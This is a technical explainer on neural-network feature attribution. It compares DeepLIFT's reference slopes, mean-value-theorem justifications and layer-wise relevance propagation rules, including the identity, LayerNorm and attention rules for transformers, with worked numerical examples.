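The reference determines z₀ at every unit, so changing it can change every slope in the network as well as every Δxᵢ. For example, with the weights and actual input fixed, a ReLU with a summed input of 2 has a slope of 1 when z₀ = 0, 0.5 when z₀ = −2, and 0.25 when z₀ = −6.

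A feature that equals its reference value always gets an attribution of 0, whatever the slopes are. If handwritten digits have a background of 0 and the reference is all zeros, background pixels therefore get no attribution, including those in the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Ancona and colleagues scaled the digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1. On that scale, the same all-zero reference is a uniform grey, so the background differs from it and can receive attribution.

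The guide to kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the original software, recommends a reference that scrambles the properties the user is interested in and keeps the rest. For a classifier of small colour photographs, using a blurred copy of the picture as the reference highlighted the outlines of objects. A black reference gave more confusing maps, possibly because the network was also responding to colour. The guide suggests checking that the model gives the expected output on the reference, and describes finding the best reference as still an open problem.

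In DNA models, much can depend on the choice of reference. These models receive four numbers for each position, a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. An all-zero reference therefore has no letter at any position, and a reference of expected frequencies, such as 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T, has a blend of letters at every position. Neither is a possible DNA sequence, whereas shuffling the input sequence produces one. Researchers usually preserve the counts of neighbouring letter pairs when they shuffle, which keeps the general composition but breaks up the motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to.

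In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) tested these references on simulated DNA. They placed motifs in shuffled sequences at the positions where they had found them in real DNA from five cell types, and trained two networks on each of the five datasets. They then measured how well the size of the attributions separated motif positions from the rest. Using several shuffled references per sequence consistently beat both the all-zero and the frequency reference, though using more than 20 added little. Replacing the Rescale multiplier with RevealCancel's in the later, fully connected layers made a small difference compared with changing the reference. The test assumes that the networks use the motifs, but Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that some motifs may have no effect in their context.

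With several references, the software computes a set of attributions for each one and averages them. Each set adds up to the output minus the output at its own reference, so the averages add up to the output minus the mean output over the references. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of references.

### Attributing the logit

Classifiers usually end in a sigmoid or a softmax, which turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Completeness has an awkward effect there. Both DeepLIFT papers use a version of this example:

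o = σ(x₁ + x₂), with a reference of x₁ = x₂ = 0

where σ is the sigmoid and the output at the reference is 0.5.

| x₁ and x₂ | Probability o | Attributions for o | Attributions for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | almost 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| 100 and 100 | almost 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

The value of x₁ is the same in both rows, but its attribution for the probability halves when x₂ also contributes. The probability can't rise by more than 0.5, so the attributions can't add up to more than that, however strong the evidence is. This makes attributions hard to compare between inputs. The usual remedy is to explain the logit, one step before the probability, as Prakash and colleagues did.

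With a softmax, the logits need a correction. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raises all of them equally has no effect on the prediction, yet it gets a positive attribution for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the mean over the n classes:

C′ₖ = Cₖ − (1/n) Σⱼ Cⱼ

where Cₖ is the feature's contribution to the logit of class k. Contributions of 5, 5 and 5 become 0, 0 and 0, and contributions of 5, 2 and −1 become 3, 0 and −3. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as those for "Rome" and "Paris", removes the shared part in the same way.

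Another reason to avoid attributing through a softmax layer is that Captum's code divides the change in each probability by the change in the logit of the same class, although each probability depends on all the logits. The attributions still add up to the change in the output, so the completeness test doesn't detect that the other logits received no share.

However, explaining the logit is different from explaining the probability. In the table, the second input doubles the logit but has almost no effect on the probability, so someone who wants to know what moved the probability may prefer the smaller numbers. Explaining the logit also doesn't prevent dilution at units inside the network. In the saturating network above, an input of 1 gets an attribution of 1 when the other input is 0, but only 0.5 when the other is also 1, because the same dilution happens at a hidden ReLU.

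## What the mean value theorem justifies

For a unit with one input, completeness fixes the reference slope, but only by requiring the input's attribution to equal the change in output. The mean value theorem gives a different reason to use this slope. For a smooth activation function, the slope equals the derivative at some point between the reference and the input.

### The theorem for one unit

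Zając (2023), in *Generalized Lagrange Theorem*, gives the classic version. If f is continuous from a to b and differentiable in between, there is a point c strictly between them where

f′(c) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

For example, if a car averages 80 kilometres an hour over a trip, its speed is exactly 80 at some moment. The textbook *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* proves the theorem by subtracting the straight line through f's two end points from f. The difference is 0 at both ends, so it has a highest or lowest point between them, where f has the same slope as the line.

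With a = z₀ and b = z, the right-hand side is the multiplier of DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. For a sigmoid whose summed input goes from 0 at the reference to 4 at the actual input, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.982, so the slope is 0.482/4 = 0.1205. The sigmoid's derivative equals this slope at c ≈ 1.81.

| Where the derivative comes from | Derivative | Estimated change in output (derivative × 4) |
|---|---|---|
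| Reference, z = 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| c ≈ 1.81 | 0.1205 | 0.482 |
| Midpoint, z = 2 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| Actual input, z = 4 | 0.0177 | 0.071 |

The multiplier is a slope that equals the derivative of f at some point, so it must lie between the smallest and largest derivatives of f. That range is 0 to 0.25 for a sigmoid and about −0.13 to 1.13 for GELU.

The theorem doesn't help calculate the slope, though, and DeepLIFT never uses c. The theorem guarantees that c exists but doesn't give its value, and the usual way to find c is to calculate the slope first and then look for a point with that derivative.

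A method limited to one gradient could guess c, and the midpoint is the obvious guess. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares gradients at the midpoint of a patch with gradients at its base point in several language models. On what the paper calls mirrored test sets, its theory predicts that moving from the base point to the midpoint roughly halves the error and reverses its sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of the 882 cases where neither error was zero. On a short stretch of any smooth curve, the same relation holds between the error of the average of the two end slopes and the error of the midpoint slope. On test sets that were not mirrored, the midpoint should have been more accurate, but on one task for each Llama model the base point was significantly closer. The counts exclude Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final scores through a scaled tanh and for which the first-order approximation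 was less accurate.

There can also be more than one c. If the sigmoid's input goes from −4 to 4, the slope is again 0.1205, and the derivative has this value at both −1.81 and 1.81. This is harmless for a single unit, because the derivative is the same at every such point.

### ReLU has no such point

In the earlier example y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's summed input goes from 1 to −1 and the reference slope is 0.5. But the ReLU's derivative is never 0.5, because it is 0 below the kink and 1 above it. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a derivative everywhere between the end points, and the ReLU has none at the kink. Zając gives the similar example of |x| between −1 and 1, where the line through the end points is horizontal but the graph has no horizontal tangent.

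Mathematicians repair this by allowing a kink to have many slopes at once. Frank Clarke's version starts from a generalised directional derivative:

f°(a; v) = lim sup of (f(t + hv) − f(t)) / h, as t approaches a and h shrinks to 0 from above

The generalized directional derivative f°(a; v) is the steepest rate of increase in the direction v that occurs arbitrarily close to a. Clarke's subdifferential at a is the set of all slopes s for which sv ≤ f°(a; v) in every direction v. At the kink of a ReLU, f° is 1 to the right and 0 to the left, which gives s ≤ 1 and −s ≤ 0, so the subdifferential is the interval from 0 to 1. Zając describes a more geometric construction, the set of limiting slopes of chords whose ends both approach the kink. When the ends are on opposite sides of the kink, the chord can have any slope between those of the two sides.

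Gérard Lebourg proved the matching mean value theorem. It covers locally Lipschitz functions, whose output near any point changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in input, and every ReLU network is one. Between the reference and the input there is a point u, and the subdifferential at u contains a slope s, such that

f(z) − f(z₀) = s(z − z₀)

In the example, u is the kink and s is 0.5.

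For ReLU, however, Lebourg's theorem implies only that the multiplier is between 0 and 1 when the reference and the input lie on opposite sides of the kink. In that case u is the kink, where the subdifferential is the whole interval [0, 1]. Backpropagation at the kink wouldn't recover 0.5 either, because software usually sets the derivative there to 0.

Softplus, (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz)), is a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. For every β, its average slope between −1 and 1 is exactly 0.5, which equals its derivative at z = 0, where ReLU has its kink.

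### Each unit has its own point

DeepLIFT multiplies the slopes of many units together. If every activation function is smooth, each slope is a derivative, but generally not one from the same run of the network. Consider two hidden sigmoids that both read a single feature x:

h₁ = σ(4x), h₂ = σ(4x − 4)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the summed input of h₁ goes from 0 to 4 and that of h₂ from −4 to 0. Both units have a reference slope of 0.1205. This slope equals the derivative of h₁ at a summed input of 1.81, where x ≈ 0.454, and the derivative of h₂ at −1.81, where x ≈ 0.546. No single value of x gives both derivatives, so a backward pass with reference slopes combines derivatives from different inputs.

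The resulting multiplier can still equal the network's gradient at some other input. If there is only one feature and the functions are smooth, the multiplier must equal the gradient at such an input, by the mean value theorem applied to the whole network. This doesn't follow from applying the theorem to each unit separately.

### One gradient for the whole output

The theorem extends to a network with many features if the output is a single number. As before, let φ(α) = S(x₀ + αΔx) be the output along the line from the reference to the input. If S is differentiable there, the one-variable theorem gives a point c between 0 and 1 where φ′(c) = φ(1) − φ(0). By the chain rule,

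S(x) − S(x₀) = Σᵢ Δxᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x₀ + cΔx)

Each term on the right can serve as a feature's attribution, and the terms add up to the change in the output. An ordinary gradient taken at a single input can therefore satisfy completeness, if the right input is found. This approach also needs no rules for individual units or products.

But these attributions may be wrong even when there is no dispute about the right answer. Give each of the two sigmoids its own feature and add their outputs:

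S = σ(4x₁) + σ(4x₂ − 4), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1)

The features don't interact, so setting either one back to 0 lowers S by 0.482, whatever the value of the other. Each should therefore get 0.482 of the total change of 0.964.

| Multipliers | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the reference | 1.000 | 0.071 | 1.071 |
| Gradient 25.4% of the way to the input | 0.781 | 0.183 | 0.964 |
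| Gradient 74.6% of the way to the input | 0.183 | 0.781 | 0.964 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.071 | 1.000 | 1.071 |
| Reference slope at each unit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.964 |

Two points on the line satisfy the theorem. The gradient at one gives x₁ more than four times as much credit as x₂, and the gradient at the other does the reverse. Both sets of attributions are complete, but neither is correct. The reference slopes give the correct attributions because each unit uses its own intermediate point.

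Lebourg's theorem leaves even more freedom in a ReLU network. The function S = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) returns the larger of two numbers. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are equal, so the ReLU stays at its kink. The subdifferential then contains every pair of slopes (s, 1 − s) with s between 0 and 1. Each pair gives attributions that add up to 1, the change in S, so the theorem permits any split of the credit, including giving all of it to either feature. If the software sets the ReLU's derivative at the kink to 0, x₂ gets all the credit, but x₁ would get it all if the same function were written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

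### Layers with several outputs

The theorem in this form fails for a hidden layer because the layer's output is a vector. The two sigmoids that share one feature are a counterexample. As x goes from 0 to 1, the layer's output (h₁, h₂) changes by (0.482, 0.482). Its derivative is (0.482, 0.363) at x = 0.454 and (0.363, 0.482) at x = 0.546. Each entry of the derivative matches the change at some x, but no x makes both entries match.

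The integral form avoids the problem by averaging over the whole line:

h(x) − h(x₀) = (∫₀¹ J(x₀ + αΔx) dα) Δx

where J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output of the layer with respect to every input. This works for each output separately, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the same average over α serves them all.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) uses both forms in one proof. TRAK is a data attribution method, which gives credit to training examples instead of input features. The proof concerns how a model's output changes after retraining without one training example. The output is a single number, so its change can be written as its gradient at an unknown point between the old and new parameters, multiplied by the change in parameters. Finding the change in parameters involves the gradient of the training loss, which is a vector, so that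 step uses an average of second derivatives along the line between the old and new parameters.

For a single activation function, the integral form gives

(f(z) − f(z₀)) / (z − z₀) = ∫₀¹ f′(z₀ + αΔz) dα

The reference slope is therefore also the average derivative between the reference and the input. This average justifies the slope better than the intermediate point does, because it involves no unknown and remains valid when the function has a single kink. In the ReLU example, the derivative is 0 over half of the interval and 1 over the other half, so the average is 0.5. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) replaces the derivative with an integral for the same function.

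Ancona and colleagues, who call the reference slope an average gradient, point out that the chain rule doesn't generally hold for such averages. There are also no derivatives to average if the line runs along a kink, as it can with the function that returns the larger of two numbers.

### Who uses the theorem

Few papers on feature attribution invoke the mean value theorem. Shrikumar and colleagues derive the Rescale rule from completeness alone. Sundararajan and colleagues use the fundamental theorem of calculus to prove that Integrated Gradients is complete. Zhang and Wang also write the error of attribution patching as an integral, although their score is a single number, so the intermediate point given by the mean value theorem would have been enough.

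The unknown point does appear in error terms, such as those given earlier for the derivatives at the input and at the reference. These error terms come from Taylor's theorem, which generalises the mean value theorem. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifiers that combine several types of data, uses one gradient to estimate how the output would change if a piece of evidence had a different value, and bounds the estimate's error with such a term. The paper warns that the bound may fail for a ReLU network if replacing the value crosses a kink.

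Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, use the same kind of expansion to get a more general result. It applies to any attribution method that is complete, gives nothing to features that never affect the output, gives a sum of models the sum of their attributions, and changes only slightly when the model changes slightly. For features between 0 and 1, the attributions then differ from a gradient multiplied by Δx by at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the model, and L measures how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the model. They suggest smoothing ReLU networks slightly so that the result applies to them, but the bound gets worse with less smoothing because sharper bends have larger curvature.

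### What remains open with several inputs

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that if a model depends on only one feature, completeness and the rule about irrelevant features determine every attribution. An activation function also depends on only one input, but that input is usually a sum of contributions from several earlier units, so the attribution still has to be divided among them.

Suppose the sigmoid's input rises from 0 to 4 because one earlier unit contributes 6 and another contributes −2. The gradient of a unit with respect to its inputs is always f′(z) times the weights, so the point where it is evaluated changes the size of the shares but not their ratio. The reference slope gives shares of 6 × 0.1205 = 0.723 and −2 × 0.1205 = −0.241. Adding the contributions one at a time instead gives 0.498 and −0.016 if the positive one comes first, or 0.863 and −0.381 if the negative one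 does. All three pairs add up to 0.482, the change in the sigmoid's output, and the mean value theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Numerical analysts meet the same problem when they simulate physical systems and want a quantity such as energy to behave correctly. They replace the gradient of the energy V with a discrete gradient ∇̄V, which satisfies

∇̄V(y, z) · (z − y) = V(z) − V(y)

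and equals the ordinary gradient when z = y. With V as the network's output, the equation is completeness. Hernández-Solano and Atencia (2022), in *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations*, note that with one variable the slope is the only solution, whereas with more variables there is a wide variety. *Metriplectic Euler-Poincaré equations* (2024) lists several. The mean value discrete gradient averages the gradient along the straight line, and the coordinate increment discrete gradient changes one variable at a time in a fixed order.

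For S = x₁x₂, with x₁ going from 0 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2, averaging the gradient along the straight line attributes 3 to each feature. Changing x₁ first attributes 0 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, and changing x₂ first attributes 6 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. A simulation can conserve energy with any of these splits because only the total matters there, but an attribution method also has to justify the split.

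## The ratio of output to input

The reference slope compares two runs of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one, because it divides the output itself among the features instead of a change in the output. Each unit's share is called its relevance. The multiplier that LRP implies at an activation function is the ratio of the function's output to its input, f(z)/z.

### Conserving relevance

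*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined LRP by a constraint before giving any formula. The relevances in each layer, from the output back to the features, must sum to S(x). This constraint, called conservation, resembles completeness, but the total is the whole output S(x) rather than S(x) − S(x₀).

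Conservation, the requirement that relevance scores sum to the output, doesn't by itself make an explanation meaningful. Suppose S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and both features are 1, so S = 1. Giving 0.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂ conserves the total, but x₂ gets positive relevance even though it lowers the score. Giving each feature the value of its own term, 3 and −2, also conserves the total.

Bach and colleagues also considered a Taylor expansion around a nearby input where the classifier's output is 0. That input would be a kind of reference, but a suitable one was hard to find, and LRP avoids the search. Searching close to the original image can lead to an image that looks the same to a person, and a straight line towards an image of another class is likely to pass through points that don't resemble natural images.

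### The epsilon rule

Suppose unit j has the summed input zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ and has already received relevance Rⱼ. Its input i gets

R(i←j) = (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a sum of 4, a relevance of 2 splits into 3 and −1. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of its shares from each. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator of this formula to prevent division by zero.

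The activation function f doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only the size of Rⱼ, so the same rule works for functions that have no derivative.

Although f is missing from the formula, Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule is their modified chain rule with g(z) = f(z)/z. They assume that ε is negligible and let the bias take a share of the relevance. The proof starts at the output and works backwards:

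1. The relevance of the output unit c is the output itself, f(z_c).
2. A unit j in the layer below gets f(z_c) · w_cj xⱼ / z_c. This is xⱼ · w_cj · g(z_c), or xⱼ times the modified derivative ∂ᵍS/∂xⱼ.
3. Now suppose that every unit i in some layer has relevance xᵢ · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ. A unit j one layer further back gets Σᵢ (wᵢⱼxⱼ / zᵢ) · xᵢ · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ.
4. Because xᵢ = f(zᵢ), the fraction xᵢ/zᵢ is g(zᵢ). The sum is therefore xⱼ · Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · g(zᵢ) · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ, which by the chain rule is xⱼ · ∂ᵍS/∂xⱼ.

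The formula thus holds one layer further back each time, all the way to the features.

A quicker way to derive the ratio is to start from the definition of relevance as a value times a multiplier. If the multiplier from f(z) to the output is m, the relevance of f(z) is f(z) · m. LRP passes this relevance to z unchanged, so the multiplier from z must be f(z) · m / z.

### Where the ratio is a slope, and where it isn't

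For ReLU, the ratio is z/z = 1 above zero and 0/z = 0 below it, the same as the derivative. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule is therefore equivalent to Gradient × Input and has the same problems with saturation and thresholds.

For other functions with f(0) = 0, the ratio f(z)/z is the slope of f between 0 and z, which is the reference slope for a unit with z₀ = 0. Like any reference slope, it stays bounded as z approaches 0. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP matches DeepLIFT for a whole network of such functions if the reference input is all zeros and there are no biases, because every unit's reference value is then 0. At z = 2, where tanh is nearly flat, its derivative is 0.07 but its ratio is 0.48, so LRP still passes relevance through a saturated tanh unit.

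If f(0) isn't 0, the numerator stays away from zero while the denominator shrinks.

| Activation function | Ratio at z = 0.01 | Derivative at z = 0.01 | Ratio at z = 2 | Derivative at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid | 50.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Softplus | 69.8 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.88 |

At z = −0.01, the sigmoid's ratio is −49.75, so a tiny change in z across zero reverses the sign of a very large multiplier. Neither function has a slope close to that size at any point. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with these two functions, and they suspect that such multipliers concentrate the attributions on a few features. Bach and colleagues had proposed the rule for ReLU and tanh, which both rise and pass through zero.

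### What the stabiliser and the biases absorb

The stabiliser changes the denominator from zⱼ to zⱼ + ε when zⱼ is positive or zero, and to zⱼ − ε when it is negative. For a sigmoid, this caps the ratio at about 0.5/ε when zⱼ is near zero, so the largest multipliers depend on ε, which the user chose for numerical reasons.

The stabiliser also removes relevance. For a positive sum, the inputs together receive

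Rⱼ · (1 − (bⱼ + ε)/(zⱼ + ε))

Suppose the inputs of a ReLU contribute 3 and −1 and the bias is 2, so the sum and the relevance are both 4. Without a stabiliser, the inputs get 3 and −1 and the bias gets 2, half of the total. With ε = 1, far larger than a practical value, the inputs get 2.4 and −0.8, the bias gets 1.6, and the remaining 0.8 is not assigned to anything.

A negative bias instead adds relevance to the inputs, so the input of the thresholded unit ReLU(x − 10) gets 10 too much, as it does with Gradient × Input. Bach and colleagues suggest sharing the bias's relevance among the inputs if necessary. This restores the total but also requires choosing how to divide the bias's relevance.

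### The identity rule for GELU and SiLU

Language models mostly use activation functions that pass through the origin. GELU is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. SiLU is x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. In both cases, the ratio of output to input is the second factor, which lies between 0 and 1.

The ratio is easy to program because the software only has to mark Φ(x) as a constant during the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation then treats the function as x times a fixed number and returns that number as the derivative. This is called the identity rule because the input receives the same relevance as the output.

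*MambaLRP* (2024) introduced the rule for SiLU in Mamba, a type of language model without attention layers, after working out how the plain gradient breaks conservation. If m is the multiplier from the output y = x · σ(x), Gradient × Input gives x a relevance of

x · (dy/dx) · m = y · m + x² · σ′(x) · m

The first term on the right is the relevance of y, and the second is surplus. At x = 2 with m = 1, the relevance grows from 1.76 to 2.18 as it passes back through one unit. Treating σ(x) as constant removes the surplus. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves this for any elementwise activation function. It also notes that GELU and SiLU need no stabiliser, since at x = 0 the output is 0 and there is no relevance to pass back.

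The ratio and the derivative of GELU can have opposite signs. At x = −1, the ratio is Φ(−1) = 0.159. The derivative is Φ(x) + x · φ(x), where φ is the normal density, which gives 0.159 − 0.242 = −0.083. GELU is negative for negative inputs and has its minimum near x = −0.75. To the left of that point, a small increase in x lowers the output, so the derivative is negative, while the ratio is always positive.

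The new value of x determines which of them predicts the effect of the change. The table starts from x = −1, where the output is −0.159.

| New value of x | True change in output | Estimate from the derivative | Estimate from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.113 | 0.083 | −0.159 |
| −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.159 | −0.083 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.167 | 0.317 |

The ratio gives the exact change in output when x is set to zero, and the right sign of the change when x is set to 1. The derivative gives a better estimate when x changes only slightly or is set to −2.

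### A reference of zero at every unit

LRP has no reference input, but when f(0) = 0, the ratio f(z)/z is the slope of f from 0 to z, so in effect every unit has a reference value of 0. In DeepLIFT, the reference value z₀ depends on the reference input and need not be 0.

For a GELU unit with summed input z = 2x − 3, raising x from its reference value of 0 to 1 moves z from −3 to −1 and lowers the output from −0.004 to −0.159, a change of −0.155. The reference slope is −0.077, so x receives 2 × −0.077 × 1 ≈ −0.155, which matches the change exactly apart from rounding. LRP instead uses the ratio of output to input, −0.159 / −1 = 0.159, which gives x a relevance of 2 × 0.159 × 1 ≈ 0.317. The bias receives −0.476, so the relevances still sum to the output of −0.159, but the relevance of x has the wrong sign as an explanation of the change in output.

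There may be no network input that makes every unit's summed input 0. If one hidden unit is GELU(x + 1) and another is GELU(x − 1), the first has a summed input of 0 at x = −1 and the second at x = 1. The ratio uses 0 as the reference for both units in the same backward pass.

Zero is a defensible reference for measuring what a GELU unit contributed to the output, because a unit with an input of 0 sends nothing to the next layer, which is a reasonable meaning for absence. It is harder to defend for explaining the difference between two prompts, since the second prompt supplies its own reference values.

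### Normalisation, attention and gates

The ratio handles activation functions, but a transformer, the usual design for language models, has other operations where Gradient × Input fails to conserve relevance. In each of them, the network multiplies or divides one quantity that depends on the input by another. The LRP rules for these operations mostly follow the same recipe as the identity rule and treat part of the calculation as constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tabulate them:

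| Operation | Name of the rule | What the software treats as constant |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, SiLU | Identity rule | Φ(x) or σ(x) |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | LN-rule | The number by which the layer divides |
| Attention | AH-rule | The attention weights |
| Multiplicative gate | Half-rule | Half of the product |
| Linear layer | 0-rule, epsilon rule or γ-rule | Nothing |

In a linear layer, the 0-rule uses the weight as its multiplier, as Gradient × Input does, while the γ-rule favours positive contributions.

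**Normalisation.** LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number therefore leaves the result unchanged, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. If S depends on the values xᵢ only through this layer, then S(cx) = S(x) for every positive c, and differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ = 0

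The relevance that Gradient × Input passes through a LayerNorm adds up to 0, whatever the layer's output. For the values 3 and −1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the layer returns 1 and −1. The first output, S, is 1 for any two values where the first is larger, so both of its gradients are 0. Treating the standard deviation as the constant 2 turns S into (x₁ − x₂)/4. The relevances are then 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed this rule and a matching one for attention after a layer-by-layer analysis of where Gradient × Input fails to conserve relevance.

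A missing normalisation rule is easy to overlook. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) developed *HiLRP*, a method for image transformers. When they extended earlier rules to newer designs, relevance fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large. The faulty maps still highlighted the right objects, so the usual localisation tests didn't expose the fault. The HiLRP software now stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

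An attention head's output for a token is a weighted sum of value vectors. The AH-rule treats the attention weights as fixed, which makes the head a linear layer, and gives each token relevance in proportion to its term in the sum. By construction, it gives no relevance to the queries and keys, which set the weights. In the Colosseum example, a component that only directs attention to the landmark would have zero relevance. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching also often misses queries and keys when attention saturates.

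AttnLRP, a set of rules that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives them a share. As Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, set out, it splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. The weights' half then goes through the softmax to the raw scores s:

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · (Rⱼ − aⱼ · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

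where aⱼ is the attention weight and Rⱼ its relevance. This is just the softmax's ordinary derivative multiplied by its input. It can lose a lot of relevance. If two scores are both 0, the weights are both 0.5, and the formula gives 0 to each score no matter how much relevance arrives. The cause is the same as for the sigmoid: the softmax of zeros isn't zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes these rules as conserving relevance locally, which holds only if the constant term of the Taylor expansion keeps its share. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, the version with AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, and the version with fixed attention weights retained 0.82.

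Many recent models use gates, which multiply the output of a SiLU or GELU by another linear function of the same input. In the earlier example of a product of 3 and 2, Gradient × Input assigns 6 to each factor, so the total is twice the output. The half-rule treats half of the product as constant, which halves both derivatives and gives each factor 3, the same split as averaging the gradient along the straight line. Treating one factor as constant instead gives all 6 to the other. *MambaLRP* uses the half-rule because it shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, and the half-rule also performed better in the paper's comparison.

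With all the constants in place, running one ordinary backward pass and multiplying the result by the input gives the LRP attributions. In *MambaLRP*, these attributions summed to a value much closer to the output score than those of Gradient × Input did, and the remaining gap came from the biases.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient:

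estimated effect = (a* − a) · ρ

As before, a and a* are the component's values on the original prompt and on the other prompt. The new factor ρ is the multiplier that the LRP rules give for the original run. The component's relevance would be a · ρ. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching and differs only in treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed RelP partly because attribution patching works poorly on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Nanda had blamed this mainly on the residual stream's large values and on LayerNorm, whose nonlinearity the LN-rule removes from the backward pass. In nearly all of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' comparisons, RelP agreed with activation patching better than attribution patching did.

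However, the change a* − a in the formula is relative to the second prompt, while the ratio inside ρ is relative to zero. The estimates therefore generally add up to neither the output nor the difference in output between the prompts. The earlier table includes a single GELU unit whose original summed input is −1. If the patch moves this input to 0, RelP is exact and attribution patching has the wrong sign, but if the patch moves it to −2, RelP has the wrong sign. Conservation can't explain why the ratio should predict the effects of patches well, so the case for RelP depends on experiments.

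RelP as tested was also only partly LRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the LN-rule, the identity rule and the 0-rule in every model, and added the half-rule in the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, which have gates. They didn't use the AH-rule in any model, so relevance passed through attention by the ordinary derivative. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and they suggest that a more careful choice of attention rule might help. They also describe having to choose rules for each model as a disadvantage compared with plain gradients.

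### Choosing rules for an architecture

The same operation can have several defensible rules, and conservation isn't always enough to choose between them. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, chose between rules by experiment. Their models read the gene activity of a cell, and a small classifier predicts the cell's type. They removed genes in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least, and measured the gap between the two curves of the classifier's score. A larger gap means the ranking better separates important genes from unimportant ones.

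| Method | Model based on Pythia-410M | Model based on Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

They chose fixed attention weights for Gemma2 and AttnLRP for Pythia and scGPT. They used the identity rule in Pythia and Gemma2 but not in scGPT, except when they attached scGPT to a second network for another task. In that second network, replacing AttnLRP with fixed attention weights hardly changed the ranking, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946.

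The two versions of LRP differ from Gradient × Input much more than they differ from each other. Selecting rules this way is reasonable if the aim is a good ranking for one model. But a removal test used to select the rules isn't independent evidence that they are right.

To avoid making a new choice for every architecture, Nishankar and colleagues sort the operations of image transformers into four types: linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisations and gates, and operations that only move values around. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance apart from biases and stabilisers, so a chain of these rules does too. A new design then only needs its operations labelled by type, unless it contains a fifth type. They fix the attention weights by default because AttnLRP's softmax rule had more than twice the conservation error on one standard model, although it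 located objects better there. They also mention research showing that the implicit reference in an LRP rule affects which evidence gets credit, which conservation does not settle.

Other researchers adopt a complete set of rules. Allouche and Keshet use AttnLRP for models that answer questions about images and sound, and drop the share of relevance that belongs to biases because it carries no information about the input. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues keep AttnLRP but argue that it omits one of the transformer's inputs, the position of each token. Some models represent this position as a vector and add it to the token's own. If the token contributes 3 to an entry of the sum and the position contributes 1, a quarter of the entry's relevance belongs to the position, and a method that scores only tokens loses it. Many newer models instead encode position by rotating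 the queries and keys. Bakish and colleagues' rule for these models requires relevance to flow through the attention weights, so it can't be combined with the AH-rule.

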